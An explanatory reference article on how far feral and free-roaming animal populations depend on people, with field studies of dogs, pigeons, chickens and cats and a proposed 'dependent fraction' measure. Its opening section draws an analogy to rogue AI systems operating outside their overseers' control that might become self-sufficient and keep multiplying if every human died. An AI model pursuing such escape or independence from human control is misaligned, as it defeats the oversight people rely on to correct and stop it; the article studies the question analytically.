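# Free-roaming and feral animals: how many live off people, and what this suggests about rogue AI

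## What it means for an animal population to depend on people

Free-roaming animals are domestic animals that nobody confines, whether or not somebody owns them. They include village dogs, barn cats and street pigeons, and also goats, pigs and horses that live in open country. Some live almost entirely on what people throw away, while others live where there are no people.

The dogs of the Mexico City dump live off people. *Only Street Dogs Are Real Dogs*, a Nautilus extract from a 2016 book by the biologist Raymond Coppinger and the science writer Lorna Coppinger, describes how they wait every day for the refuse trucks. They use almost no energy to reach their food and none to kill it, and their pups begin to scavenge soon after weaning. By contrast, the goats that people put ashore in the late 1950s on Pinta, an uninhabited island in the Galápagos, multiplied by eating the island's own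 plants. If every person disappeared, the dogs would lose their food supply within days, while the goats would keep theirs. The same difference matters for rogue AI, meaning AI systems that act outside the control of those responsible for them. Such systems might run only on computers that people power and repair, or they might become self-sufficient AI, able to keep running and multiplying if every human died.

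Most populations are harder to classify than these two, partly because the usual terms don't distinguish between where an animal's ancestors came from, where it lives, what it eats and whether it could survive without people.

### Domestic, feral, commensal and synanthropic

*Going Wild in the City* (2023) gives the conventional account of domestication, which begins when people take a wild species out of its original setting. Over generations, selection under human influence makes the species better suited to human purposes. Dogs, goats, chickens and pigeons are domestic in this sense wherever they live.

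A feral population descends from domestic animals but lives and breeds without a keeper. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) uses "feral" in a similar way, for free-living organisms with mainly domestic ancestry. It notes that people still feed some feral cats and horses, and that feral organisms often live in cities and farm fields, far from wilderness. According to the paper, animals become feral when people stop trying to help them reproduce. "Feral" therefore describes ancestry and the absence of a keeper, and a feral population may depend on people completely or not at all.

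Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, use "domestic" and "feral" differently. They call a population domestic only if it cannot sustain itself outside an environment that human activity creates. They call its descendants feral only if they have evolved to live without that environment, as Australia's dingoes have. Under these definitions a barn cat is not feral, and, as the journalist Brookshire (2025) noted, bedbugs are domestic but horses and pigs are not. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (2025) contains a much broader definition, which covers every organism that evolves in response to human activity, including urban birds and hunted animals.

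The proposal of Lord and colleagues has the merit of putting dependence at the centre, but it makes all domestic animals dependent on people by definition, so it can't be used to ask how many of them are. The conventional senses leave that question open, so they are better for studying it.

*Our Current Understanding of Commensalism* (Mathis and Bronstein, 2020) defines commensalism as an interaction in which one species benefits and the other experiences no net effect. Researchers who study animals around people also use the word to mean that the animals need what people provide. From here on, a commensal population is one that needs resources people supply, such as refuse or buildings, but has little effect on people's survival and reproduction. A synanthropic population lives among people and benefits from them, but would persist without them.

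### Dependence as the mark of a commensal

An older scheme classified commensals by where they lived. "True commensals" lived entirely in houses, "occasional commensals" moved in and out, and "obligate commensals" could survive in a region only by using houses, as black rats do in northern Europe. In *An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments*, Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues (2016) argued for classifying animals by what they need instead, and proposed the term "anthrodependent" for those that rely on resources of human origin, whatever their effect on people.

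Their examples show that where an animal lives can be a poor guide to whether it depends on people. Kestrels roost in buildings without depending on them. Some brown rats live on farmland, where a definition based on proximity would miss them, yet researchers have tracked such rats travelling 3 to 6 km in a night to feed at refuse sites. Urban foxes often den at the edge of their range and enter the built-up area only to feed. An animal can also depend on people through another species. A cat that never touches refuse but lives on the mice in a grain store relies on people indirectly, since the mice would disappear if the grain were removed.

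Hulme-Beaman and colleagues compare populations on three scales: how far the animals' home range overlaps with human surroundings, how much of what people provide they consume, and how well they compete in the natural habitat nearby. A population with high overlap and high consumption is commensal. If it also competes poorly in the nearby natural habitat, it is an obligate commensal, wholly dependent on people. Animals that scavenge regularly, but whose behavior suggests they could live without it, are classed separately as anthropophilic.

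The scheme also allows for commensal populations that compete well in natural habitat, which is a weakness because it is unclear in what sense those populations depend on people. The third scale matters most for questions about persistence, but it is the hardest to measure, because watching animals feed at a dump doesn't show how well they would compete in the woods.

The framework applies to populations, not species, and this part of it has held up well. Lord and colleagues give several examples. Most polecats on farms and rubbish dumps benefit from the dense prey there but don't need it, while those in the coldest parts of the species' range need warm buildings to survive the winter. Whether house cats depend on people also varies between populations. Lord and colleagues found no self-sustaining cat population living apart from people in the cat's original Eurasian range, where it has natural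 competitors. (In a self-sustaining population, births at least replace deaths without new arrivals.) Australia has such populations even in the Gibson Desert, though at much lower densities.

### Dependence over generations, with genetic change

Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework* (2024). The population must both depend on human resources over multiple generations and differ genetically from the ancestral, non-commensal form.

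They define dependence more exactly than Hulme-Beaman and colleagues did. A population depends on people if it would die out or decline significantly in numbers or range without the resources it gets from them. Researchers would judge this case by case, through observation and demographic modelling. The authors cite Singapore, where the number of pigeons at open food centres fell by more than half during COVID-19 restrictions. American black bears that raid urban food waste do not meet the condition, because they use the waste opportunistically. The authors expect that some dependent populations would disappear and others would only shrink, depending on the number and type of resources they use.

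Fawthrop and colleagues include the genetic condition because they regard commensalism as an evolutionary adaptation. House sparrows meet this condition, but the researchers recognise that some populations may depend on human resources without having diverged from their ancestors, and place these in a separate region of their diagram.

The two frameworks can classify a newly feral population differently. Suppose a few hundred abandoned dogs breed at a town dump and would starve without it. Under the 2016 framework, they are commensal as soon as they depend on the dump. Under the 2024 definition, they are not, because they have not depended on it for enough generations or become genetically different from their ancestors. They fall into the dependent-but-undifferentiated region. That placement is a little awkward, because Fawthrop and colleagues had wild species in mind and their definition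 does not specify which ancestor to use for a domestic one. The dogs hardly differ from the household dogs they descend from, but they differ a great deal from wolves, their remote ancestors, for reasons unrelated to the dump. If the abandoned animals were goats that could live on the surrounding hills, they would not be commensal under either framework.

The genetic condition can be dropped when the question is whether a population would persist. Abandoned dogs that live off a dump will starve when it closes, whether they are the first generation there or the fiftieth. In *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, Kohl (2025) adds that a population can become dependent without evolving, because its surroundings change. For example, birds that nest in tree cavities come to need nest boxes once people have felled the old forest. Kohl meant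 this as an objection to including dependence in the definition of domestication, and it is a good one. It also means that dependence is a relation between a population and a place, so the same animals could depend on people on one side of a mountain range but not on the other.

### Whether "parasitic" is the right word

In ecology, a parasite benefits from its host and harms it. Even complete dependence on people would not be enough to make dump dogs or city pigeons parasites. Anyone who calls them parasitic has to show that they harm people, and their effects on people are mixed.

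Hulme-Beaman and colleagues point out that feral cats, for example, carry toxoplasmosis, a disease that infects people, but also eat rodents, which carry many more diseases and compete with people for food. They doubt that anyone can currently weigh these harms and benefits against each other, and suggest calling the relationship "fluctuating and complex". The balance may also have changed over time. Dunn (2025), in *'Parasites of human societies'*, observes that house cats look superficially like parasites today, because Americans alone give them some 15 billion calories of food a day, roughly what the people of New York City eat. In early farming villages, however, cats were probably useful because they killed mice. Dunn hypothesizes that they became less useful when cities began to store more grain than any number of cats could guard.

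*Dogs*, by Coppinger and Coppinger, discusses village dogs under the heading of commensalism and working dogs under mutualism, where both sides gain. Surprisingly, the term "parasitism" appears in the heading of the part on household dogs, rather than being applied to the village dogs that scavenge at dumps.

Researchers have disagreed over whether the house mice that moved into the settlements of hunter-gatherers in the Levant about 15,000 years ago were parasites. Dekel and colleagues held that they were. Weissbrod, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Preagricultural commensal niches for the house mouse and origins of human sedentism*, replied that mice do not depend on human hosts for their existence, and that the harm they do by eating food and spreading disease is indirect. The reply is only partly convincing. Stolen grain is a direct loss to whoever stored it, and Hulme-Beaman and colleagues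 cite an estimate that pests consume 5 to 15% of cereals on average. The claim that mice do not depend on human hosts holds only if "host" means a human body and excludes the household and its food stores.

Fawthrop and colleagues also exclude the human body as a resource. Similarly, Lord and colleagues count body lice as domestic, since they need clothing, but not head lice, which need hair. Kohl asks why the difference between clothing and hair should matter, and it is hard to see a good answer.

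Fawthrop and colleagues offer the most workable approach, which measures costs and benefits only by their effects on survival and reproduction. A relationship is commensal when the animals gain much more than people gain or lose overall. Pigeons that foul a roof easily meet this definition, but a dog population that regularly gives people rabies might not. Whether the animals harm people has no bearing on whether they would survive without people, and calling them "commensal" or "dependent" avoids prejudging the harm.

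### Four things people may supply

The most obvious thing these animals get from people is food, including refuse, crops, stored grain and deliberate feeding. The amounts are large. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues cite figures for New York City of about 2.6 kg of food litter dropped in the streets per person per year, and at least 50 kg of household food waste. How steady the supply is depends on the place. The Coppingers describe the Mexico City dump as having almost no seasonal variation, but on farmland food is plentiful at some times and scarce at others as people harvest, store and cart away the crop. Even in cities, redevelopment or a change in waste collection can abruptly end a local supply.

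Animals can depend on people for shelter but not for food. Barn swallows nest on human structures but probably eat nothing that people provide, so a survey of their diet would show no connection with people. The polecats that need heated buildings in winter are another example.

People also add animals to these populations by abandoning pets or letting them stray. A sink population has more deaths than births and lasts only because new animals keep arriving, though it can look healthy for decades. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues report, citing earlier fieldwork, that feral dog populations living off people persist only because new strays join them. If that is right, the dogs depend on owners elsewhere as well as on the dump, and they would die out without new strays even if the dump still had plenty of food.

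Finally, people make habitats safer or wetter. *How being synanthropic affects the gut bacteriome and mycobiome*, a study of two mouse species, lists lower predation among the advantages of living with people. Lord and colleagues mention a camera-trap survey that covered 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms. The cameras recorded cats only at farms still in use, which gave them food and a refuge from predators. In dry country, water from a stock trough or a leaking pipe may help a population as much as refuse does.

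People also started some populations by transporting the animals, as with goats on islands and cats in Australia. Neither population would exist otherwise. This contribution is easy to confuse with the other four, but it only explains how a population began. An island goat population may have needed nothing from people since then.

### The removal test and the dependent fraction

The removal test is to ask what would happen to a population if people, or one thing they supply, were gone. Fawthrop and colleagues use a version of this test. So do Lord and colleagues, who ask whether a population would lose out to competitors, fall to predators or run short of resources if its human-made surroundings suddenly disappeared.

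Historical events occasionally provide the test. Lord and colleagues recount that in the Levant, house mice displaced Macedonian mice when people settled down at the start of the Natufian period, and Macedonian mice regained the ground when people became more mobile again. The house mice could still live outdoors, but Macedonian mice were better at it, so the result of the test depends on which competitors are present.

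More often the test remains a thought experiment, and people can then answer different questions without noticing. National Geographic asked two specialists about a world without humans. Pierce expected dogs to do fine because they are so adaptable, while Woods questioned how long they would last without human waste to pick at. According to an article in The Conversation, free-ranging dogs depend almost exclusively on resources such as dumps and handouts to survive, and those without the right traits would gradually decline. These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the world's dogs could die while the rest founded lasting populations. Dogs would then survive, even though nearly all of them had depended on people.

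A number helps to keep the two claims apart. The dependent fraction is the part of a population that would be lost in the removal test:

dependent fraction = 1 − (numbers without the human input ÷ numbers with it)

If a town has 1,000 pigeons and would have 400 without discarded food, the dependent fraction for that food is 1 − 400/1,000, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that the population would be just as large without the input, and a value of 1 means that it would vanish. The measure is this reference's own, since the ecologists discussed above use a "significant" decline as their criterion and set no figure. Both counts are for the same area, with all other conditions the same. The count without the input is the number after the population has settled, because it may crash and partly recover, or dwindle over several generations. Animals that move to the next district do not count as lost.

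The share of human food in the diet is a different quantity, and two invented cases show how far apart they can be.

In the first, 1,000 pigs live at the edge of a town and get 80% of their food from refuse. The woods behind the town are full of roots and acorns, which the pigs mostly ignore because refuse is easier to get. When the town seals its bins, the pigs move into the woods, which can feed 900 of them. The dependent fraction is 1 − 900/1,000, or 0.1.

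In the second, 1,000 dogs live in a mountain valley and get only 20% of their yearly food from refuse. They eat nearly all of that refuse during about ten weeks of deep snow, when there is nothing else to eat. Without refuse, most of the dogs starve in the first winter, and the population settles at 50. The dependent fraction is 1 − 50/1,000, or 0.95.

Ranked by diet, the pigs look four times as dependent as the dogs, but by the removal test the dogs are more than nine times as dependent as the pigs. A population's dependence is determined by whether it has substitute food at the worst time of year and how many animals that food can feed. If the woods had held food for only 300 pigs, the pigs' dependent fraction would have been 0.7, even with the same diet and the same willingness to switch.

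The fraction also depends on what is removed. Removing only refuse leaves traffic, poison and dog catchers in place, but removing people takes those away too. Some populations that would shrink without refuse might so hold steady, or even grow, without people. If a population would grow, the formula gives a negative result, which counts as 0.

The fractions for separate inputs also can't be added to get a total. If 500 pigeons need both spilled grain to eat and a bridge to nest on, losing either one eliminates them all, so the dependent fraction is 1 for the grain and 1 for the bridge. If 500 dogs can live equally well on a dump or on handouts, removing just one of these kills none of them, so each fraction is 0, even though removing both would kill them all.

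## Where free-roaming animals live and what they eat

Researchers can seldom run the removal test, so most evidence on dependence is indirect. It comes from counting animals in different places, watching them feed, and analysing their droppings or hair.

### Dogs: waste, carcasses and handouts

*Anthropogenic Food Subsidy to a Commensal Carnivore* (Butler, Brown and du Toit, 2018) is one of the most detailed studies of what free-roaming dogs eat. The fieldwork took place in 1995 and 1996 in rural Zimbabwe, in a 33 km² farming area beside a wildlife reserve. The area had 937 people and 236 dogs, all of which had owners and roamed freely. Over 18 months, the researchers collected 945 droppings from 72 dogs. They also followed 16 adult dogs for 486 hours and estimated the weight of everything the dogs ate.

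By weight, 49% of the dogs' observed diet was the meat, bones and skin of mammals, 22% was sadza (the maize porridge that is the local staple), and 21% was human faeces. Faeces were plentiful because 92% of households had no latrine, and they had more than twice the protein of sadza and about the same energy. Counting crops and dead livestock, 88% of the food by weight came from people. The dogs got only 13% of their food from people deliberately feeding them, and scavenged almost all the rest, mostly in the fields and bush around the homesteads.

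The droppings and the observations gave different results. Counting how often a food appears in droppings exaggerates the importance of small items. Vegetables and fruit appeared in 70% of droppings but made up only 2% of the weight eaten. The observations were biased too, because the researchers told owners three or four days in advance that they were coming, and owners who hunted illegally in the reserve may have stayed at home. The droppings contained the remains of 18 species of wild mammal, but the observers saw dogs eat only five. Wild meat may have been a larger part of the dogs' diet than the observations suggest, although some of it would have come from their owners' hunting.

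The timing of the food supply probably matters more than the 88% figure. Carcasses turned up erratically, and fruit, vegetables and insects were seasonal, but sadza and faeces appeared in the droppings at a steady rate all year. Most adult dogs were in good condition, and the dogs' body condition showed no seasonal pattern. Human food seems to have sustained them when other food was scarce.

Butler and colleagues doubt that building latrines would reduce the number of dogs, because the dogs could switch to other waste. They did not test this, but they note that dogs are also in good condition in parts of Zimbabwe with better sanitation.

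Researchers disagree about whether city dogs live mainly on refuse or on handouts. In *'Stray appetites'*, a study of Bangalore, India, Bhalla, Kemmers and colleagues (2021) found that houses best predicted the number of dogs, followed by bakeries and then garbage. They chose 28 squares in the north of the city, each 248 metres across, and cycled through every street in nearly all of them four times over two days. They identified 761 individual dogs from photographs, and mapped houses, bakeries, restaurants, butchers and garbage piles as possible predictors.

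The researchers concluded that a small proportion of households can sustain a large dog population by feeding it directly. They put the proportion of houses that feed dogs at 10% in upper-class areas, 16% in middle-class areas and 18% in lower-class areas. However, these percentages do not come from a survey of feeding. The researchers calculated them with this formula:

share of houses feeding dogs = dogs ÷ (houses × 1.4)

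The figure of 1.4 is the average number of dogs that one household supported in an earlier study of villages in South Africa and Indonesia. Lower-class squares had an average of 57.4 dogs and 233 houses, which gives 57.4 ÷ (233 × 1.4), or about 18%. The formula assumes that households feed every dog, so it would give the same answer if the dogs lived entirely on refuse. About half of the residents interviewed for another part of the study said that they fed street dogs, but they were not a representative sample.

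The link between dogs and houses is more solid, but it has more than one explanation. Houses also produce refuse, and people in densely built areas may lose or abandon more dogs. The study does show that large garbage piles cannot explain where most of Bangalore's dogs live, because the piles were uncommon and many of the dense neighbourhoods with the most dogs had none in their narrow streets.

De Melo, da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *The Influence of Community Feeders and Commercial Food Outlets*, used a similar method in Divinópolis, a city in southeast Brazil. They photographed 554 dogs in eight neighbourhoods during five rounds of fieldwork over a year, and recorded the positions of food outlets and "community feeders", places where households put out food for dogs. The dogs clustered around both, and the study detected this association up to 500 metres away. The median distance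 from dogs to feeders was 1.2 km, and to outlets 1.4 km.

De Melo and colleagues take the shorter distance as a sign that feeders matter more. The difference is statistically significant, but 200 metres is weak evidence when both distances are over a kilometre, and nobody recorded what the dogs ate. The food sites moved somewhat during the year, and the clusters stayed close to them. The dogs may have followed the food, but residents may also have put out food where they saw dogs.

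### Pigeons and high-rise buildings

City pigeons depend on buildings as well as food. In *Human activities and landscape features interact to closely define the distribution*, Tang, Low and colleagues (2018) measured both in Singapore. They counted pigeons for ten minutes at each of 400 points across the main island and recorded the distance to every bird or group they saw. Observers miss more birds the farther away they are, so the researchers used the distances to estimate how many they had missed. They estimated a total of about 190,000 pigeons, plus or minus about 60,000.

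High-rise districts had 12.1 pigeons per hectare, compared with 2.5 in low-rise districts, 2.3 in industrial zones, and 1.7 in parks and other open vegetation. The observers saw no pigeons in dense woodland, where the density estimated from the statistical model was 0.47 per hectare.

The model that best fitted the counts used only the type of landscape and the amount of deliberate feeding:

expected pigeon groups = e^(0.437 + 0.023F + L)

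Here F is the intensity of feeding, and L is a number for the landscape, such as 2.544 for high-rise districts and 1.421 for low-rise ones. With equal feeding, a high-rise district would have about 3.1 times as many pigeons as a low-rise one (e^(2.544 − 1.421)). The two effects multiply, so the same increase in feeding also adds about three times as many birds in the high-rise district. Tang and colleagues explain this by the pigeon's ancestry. Wild rock pigeons nest on cliffs, and tall buildings offer similar ledges, out of reach of predators. A district with few places to nest would therefore support fewer pigeons on the same amount of food.

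The feeding data may be biased, because they come from about 7,000 incidents that people reported to government agencies, and residents are probably more likely to report feeding where pigeons already annoy them. The researchers also had no data on litter or food waste, so they could not compare it with deliberate feeding. They tested human population density, which should roughly track waste, but their best model did not include it. This gives some support to their view that deliberate feeding matters more than waste.

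Singapore's pigeon population appears to sustain itself without depending on immigration. The city had only a few hundred pigeons about fifty years before the study. DNA from 144 birds suggests that the present population grew from a small, genetically uniform group, with little immigration from Malaysia. Births on the island must have produced most of the increase.

### Chickens in towns and forests

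There is much less research on free-roaming chickens, and much of it is about their genes, not their food. In Florida they live in urban areas such as Key West and Ybor City, a district of Tampa with nightclubs and restaurants, according to WGCU News's *Florida Chickens Are Subjects Of Evolutionary Biology Research* (2017). Some people feed them. Keys Weekly's *Key West makes it illegal to feed roaming chickens* reports that one resident complained to the city commission about a neighbour who fed them from a 50-pound bag. The evidence for Miami is even weaker. The *Feral Chicken Management Plan for Bermuda* (2025), from Bermuda's Department of Environment and Natural Resources, lists downtown Miami among places where feral chickens are a nuisance, but its source is an internet search from 2012. None of these reports measures what the birds eat.

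Bermuda's feral chickens live around houses and restaurants, and also in woods, nature reserves, farmland and golf courses, according to the department. Their numbers apparently rose after a hurricane destroyed many coops in 1987. Nobody has formally estimated the population, according to the plan, although an earlier version, the Bermuda Government's *Feral Chicken Management Plan* (2013), put it at 30,000 or more in 2011.

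Some residents feed the chickens, but the department believes the birds quickly move to other food when one source disappears. If so, feeding may affect where the chickens gather more than how many there are. Kim, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) call the population self-sustaining in *Microbiota profiles and intestinal immunity in Bermuda feral chickens*, but they studied gut microbes and immune responses in 21 birds and did not measure births or deaths. For diet, they only looked informally at gut contents and give no proportions, but they found snails, insects, seeds, shoots, and garbage from homes and businesses.

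The best evidence of chickens living in forest comes from the Hawaiian island of Kauai, but the birds' ancestry complicates it. Polynesian settlers brought red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, to Hawaii centuries ago. *Introduced Species Accounts* (1986), part of a survey of Hawaii's forest birds, cites an estimate of about 1,000 junglefowl (give or take 750) in Kauai's native forests and about 5,000 on the whole island. They lived mainly along the edges of fairly moist, partly open forest and ate seeds, fruit, insects and other small invertebrates.

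Domestic chickens joined them later, especially after storms in the 1980s and 1990s wrecked the island's coops. Today's birds descend mainly from domestic chickens. In *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, 20 of the 23 birds tested carried a maternal lineage found in European domestic chickens, and the other three carried an older Pacific one. *Population structure and hybridisation in a population of Hawaiian feral chickens* dates the mixing to around 1981. It also shows that birds in the north and west, towards the forests of Koke'e and Alaka'i, are genetically closer to wild junglefowl than birds in the east.

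The chickens whose forest life is best documented are thus the least domestic, so their success is weak evidence of what backyard chickens could do. Even these forest birds have had some help from people. Pyle and Pyle, in *The Birds of the Hawaiian Islands*, found that junglefowl counts rose between 1972 and 1991, and thought this was partly because tourists fed the birds at Koke'e State Park.

Studies from elsewhere fill part of the gap in diet data. Mwalusanya, Katule and colleagues (2002), in *Nutrient status of crop contents of rural scavenging local chickens in Tanzania*, examined the crops of 144 village chickens (the crop is a pouch where a bird stores food before digesting it). They found mainly grain, bran, green plants, insects, worms and kitchen waste, in proportions that varied with season and climate. Because these birds had owners and scavenged in villages, the study doesn't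 show what chickens would eat away from a village. *Cecal Microbial Hydrogen Cycling Potential Is Linked to Feed Efficiency Phenotypes* describes field reports that found wild junglefowl in Thailand only in and around bamboo forest. Adults there ate mostly fruit and seeds, followed by insects.

Predators may affect where free-roaming animals live as much as food does. Kauai has far more junglefowl than the other Hawaiian islands, and the usual explanation is that it lacks the small Indian mongoose, which people introduced elsewhere in Hawaii. In *Has the Small Indian Mongoose Become Established on Kaua‘i Island, Hawai‘i?* (2015), Duffy, Elliott and colleagues compared road surveys on three islands. They found mongooses on Oahu and Maui but no sign of a significant population on Kauai, despite more than 200 reported sightings, one road-kill and two captures there.

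This fits the explanation but does not establish it. *Introduced Species Accounts* lists several other suggested reasons why junglefowl became rare or died out on most islands, including cats, hunting, interbreeding with domestic chickens and the loss of forest. Bermuda also has few animals that kill adult chickens, and its feral cats and chickens share the feeding stations that people set up for the cats. A comparison of a few islands cannot separate these causes. A stronger test would be to remove mongooses from part of an island and see whether more nests survive, but none of these studies did that.

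If predators do keep chickens out of the forest on other islands, people may be providing the birds with safety as well as food. On the island of Hawaii, small numbers of junglefowl live near people, and the survey team suspected that escaped or released domestic birds sustained the wild population. That would make it a sink population, one that would decline without new arrivals, regardless of what its birds eat.

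### Cats on Tokunoshima

A study of cats on the Japanese island of Tokunoshima shows how much the choice of method can affect the result. About 25,000 people live on the island, and forest covers 43% of it. In *Predation on endangered species by human-subsidized domestic cats on Tokunoshima Island*, Maeda, Nakashita and colleagues (2019) studied 208 cats trapped in forest at least 500 metres from any village and 54 trapped in or near villages. The authorities called the forest cats "feral" and the village cats "stray", and assumed that the two groups lived separately.

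Of the 198 cat droppings the researchers first examined, only 23.7% contained artificial items such as plastic or paper. One in five droppings from forest cats contained the remains of forest animals, including endangered rabbits and rats, while none from village cats did. On this evidence, the forest cats seem to live mainly by hunting and only occasionally eat garbage.

However, droppings show only what a cat ate in the last few days, and pet food leaves almost nothing in them to identify. The researchers therefore also measured stable isotopes in the cats' hair. These are forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight and do not decay. Foods differ in their ratios of heavy to light carbon and nitrogen, and an animal's hair takes up these ratios as it grows, so hair shows the diet over a much longer period.

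Scientists express each ratio as a difference, in parts per thousand, from a standard. On Tokunoshima the averages were:

| | Carbon | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Pet food | −18.9 | 4.6 |
| Black rats (farmland prey) | −20.9 | 6.4 |
| Forest mammals | −24.8 | 1.6 |
| Hair of forest cats | −17.4 | 7.0 |

A cat's body retains slightly more of the heavy isotopes than of the light ones, so its hair does not directly match any of the foods. The researchers measured this shift in cats that had lived on pet food in a shelter for up to 536 days, and found it was 2.3 for carbon and 2.8 for nitrogen. Subtracting these amounts from the hair values gives an average diet of about −19.7 for carbon and 4.2 for nitrogen, which is close to pet food and far from forest mammals.

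The last step is to find the mixture of foods that would produce those values. The three unknown shares can be calculated because the mixture must match the carbon value, match the nitrogen value and add up to 100%. Maeda and colleagues used a statistical model that also allows for variation among individual animals and foods. They estimated that human-supplied food made up 67.8% of the forest cats' diet, farmland animals 17.9% and forest animals 14.3%. The result for village cats was almost identical, with 69.0% of their diet supplied by people.

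The exact split is uncertain, even though it is reported with decimals. Solving the three conditions using only the averages gives about 86% pet food, 13% forest animals and almost no rats, even though 24% of the droppings contained rat remains. Pet food and rats have fairly similar values, so the method can easily confuse them. The share of forest animals is more certain, because both calculations give about one-seventh.

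Two other results support the main finding. The researchers estimated that the prey in the droppings made up only 24% of what the cats needed to eat, so most of their food had left no trace that could be counted. The hair of forest cats also did not differ significantly from that of nine indoor cats that ate only pet food. The most likely explanation is that the cats hunted in the forest for a few days at a time and went back to the villages to eat. Some had certainly been in the villages before, because 31 of the 208 forest cats had the clipped ear that marks a cat caught and sterilised as a stray.

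The bait could still have biased the sample. The traps contained cat food or fried chicken, which might attract cats that already knew human food more than cats that lived only by hunting, so the forest could have held some independent cats that the researchers never caught.

### What diet can show

Maeda and colleagues caution that a diet high in human food does not necessarily mean the cat population needs it, because the cats may simply prefer it. They call for research on whether feeding increases the number of cats, and suggest checking whether cats are densest where people are. That check would help but could not settle the question, because people also abandon cats near where they live.

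Animals that eat little human food may still depend on it, like the hypothetical dogs that need refuse only during deep snow. On Tokunoshima, even some of the cats' wild prey may depend on people. The black rats they eat live around farms and villages, and would probably become scarcer if the farms disappeared.

Diet can show how much more food the animals would have to find for themselves without human food. Wild prey, including rats, made up about 32% of the forest cats' diet, so the same number of cats would need 1 ÷ 0.32, or about three times, as much prey as they catch now. If they could find that much all year round, the dependent fraction would be 0. If they could catch no more than they do today, the island would support about a third of its present cats, and the dependent fraction would be about 0.68. It could be higher if hungry cats used up their prey. The second outcome seems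 closer to the truth, because black rats are scarce in the forest and several of the native animals that the cats hunt there are already endangered.

The dogs in Zimbabwe depended much more on food from people. Only about 12% of the food observers saw them eat came from the wild, so they would need roughly eight times as much wild food to replace what came from people. In 486 hours of observation, the only animals the dogs killed were insects.

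## Births, deaths and new arrivals among free-roaming dogs

Hulme-Beaman and colleagues reported that feral dogs living off people persist only because new strays join them. Studying droppings or simply counting the dogs would not reveal this dependence on strays.

### How arrivals keep up the numbers

The simplest model of such a population is:

next year's number = λ × this year's number + arrivals

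Lambda (λ) is the factor by which the population would change in a year without new arrivals. It combines the adults that survive the year with the pups that survive to join them. Births balance deaths if λ is 1, and the population would shrink without newcomers if it is below 1.

Suppose that λ is 0.8 and that 20 dogs arrive each year. A population of 100 then loses 20 dogs a year and gains 20, so it stays at 100. A population of any other starting size also settles at this level, which equals arrivals ÷ (1 − λ). If dog catchers removed half of the 100 dogs, the remaining 50 would become 60 after one year and 68 after two, and an observer might mistakenly attribute the recovery to breeding. If arrivals stopped, the 100 dogs would fall to 80, 64, 51, 41 and then 33 over five years, halving in about three.

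A steady count is therefore weak evidence that a population sustains itself. A population could stay at 100 dogs with a λ of 0.5 and 50 arrivals a year, or with a λ of 1 and no arrivals. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to record births, deaths and arrivals separately.

The ecologist H. Ronald Pulliam gave the classic account of such populations in a 1988 paper, *Sources, Sinks, and Population Regulation*. In a source population, births exceed deaths, and the surplus animals move elsewhere. They can sustain a sink larger than the source. For example, 100 animals with a λ of 1.2 produce a surplus of 20 a year, enough to replace the 20 that a sink of 200 animals with a λ of 0.9 loses each year. Two-thirds of the animals would then live where they cannot replace themselves. Pulliam was writing about habitats, but for free-roaming dogs the source may be households that feed and protect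 dogs that later stray.

But λ may rise when arrivals stop, because newcomers compete with residents for food and space. Suppose that λ is 1.3 in an almost empty area and falls by 0.005 for every dog living there. With 20 arrivals a year, this population also settles at 100 dogs, where λ is also 0.8. If arrivals stop, λ rises as the number of dogs falls, and the population settles at 60, where λ is 1. The dependent fraction for arrivals is therefore 0.4, whereas it would be 1 if λ stayed at 0.8. A λ below 1 shows that a population is a sink at its present size, but not that it would die out without newcomers.

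### The feral dogs of Abruzzo

Researchers in the mountains of Abruzzo, about 100 km east of Rome, followed a group of dogs closely enough to tell those born into the group from those that joined it. In *The ecology and behaviour of feral dogs*, Boitani, Francisci and Ciucci (2016) say they chose the group as an example of truly feral dogs. Nobody gave the dogs food or shelter on purpose, and they consistently avoided people. The detailed figures come from an earlier chapter by the same team in *The Domestic Dog* (1995), edited by Serpell.

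Between February 1984 and May 1987, the researchers trapped nine adult dogs and fitted them with radio collars. They recorded nearly 8,000 locations, followed tracks in the snow and watched dens. The dogs fed mainly at village dumps, where food was effectively unlimited. The researchers found no evidence that the dogs killed livestock or wild animals.

The group varied from 3 to 15 dogs. It reached 15 in the summer of 1984, when 11 pups joined the 4 adults. Its core was usually two pairs. When one partner died or disappeared, a free-roaming dog from the villages usually took its place. New dogs arrived when a female was in heat.

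The females had 40 pups in 11 litters. Of these, 28 died within 70 days, 9 more within 120 days, and 1 more within the year. Only 2 pups (5%) lived past the age of one. Most deaths seem to have come at two to three months, when the pups began to move away from the den. A fox killed three of them, and most of the others disappeared.

Meanwhile, poison bait killed seven adults, someone shot an 18-month-old female, local people captured one dog, and one adult disappeared. To replace these ten dogs, one in four of the 40 pups would have had to survive, five times the actual rate. At least four adults joined from outside, and only 3 of the 11 adults in the study were definitely wild-born.

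Boitani and Ciucci (1995), in *Comparative Social Ecology of Feral Dogs and Wolves*, concluded that feral dogs "are not reproductively self-sustaining". They wrote that the dogs depend indirectly on people for food, space and "co-optable individuals", meaning other dogs that can join the group.

The evidence for Abruzzo is good, but it covers one small group over about three years. If two more pups had survived, the survival rate would have doubled. Boitani and Ciucci called for research in other conditions and over several generations. Their conclusion also does not apply to every dog living wild, since dingoes maintain their numbers without help from people.

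In another chapter of the book, Macdonald and Carr report observations of the same group from 1981 to 1983, which offer a partial check. They counted ten adults in the summer of 1981 and eight two years later. In that time the group lost seven dogs and gained three of its own pups and two outsiders. Without the outsiders, the ten dogs would have become seven, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.84 a year. Pups born in the group contributed more in this period than later, a difference Macdonald and Carr attribute to chance. Even so, the pups replaced fewer than half the losses. In the autumn of 1983, poison killed all but one member of the group.

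People were also a major reason the group needed recruits, because they killed or captured nine of the ten adults lost between 1984 and 1987. If they had stopped killing dogs but kept the dumps open, the two surviving pups might have come close to replacing the remaining losses, at least for a few years. The result of the removal test therefore depends on whether we remove only the new arrivals or remove people altogether, which would end both the killing and the supply of refuse.

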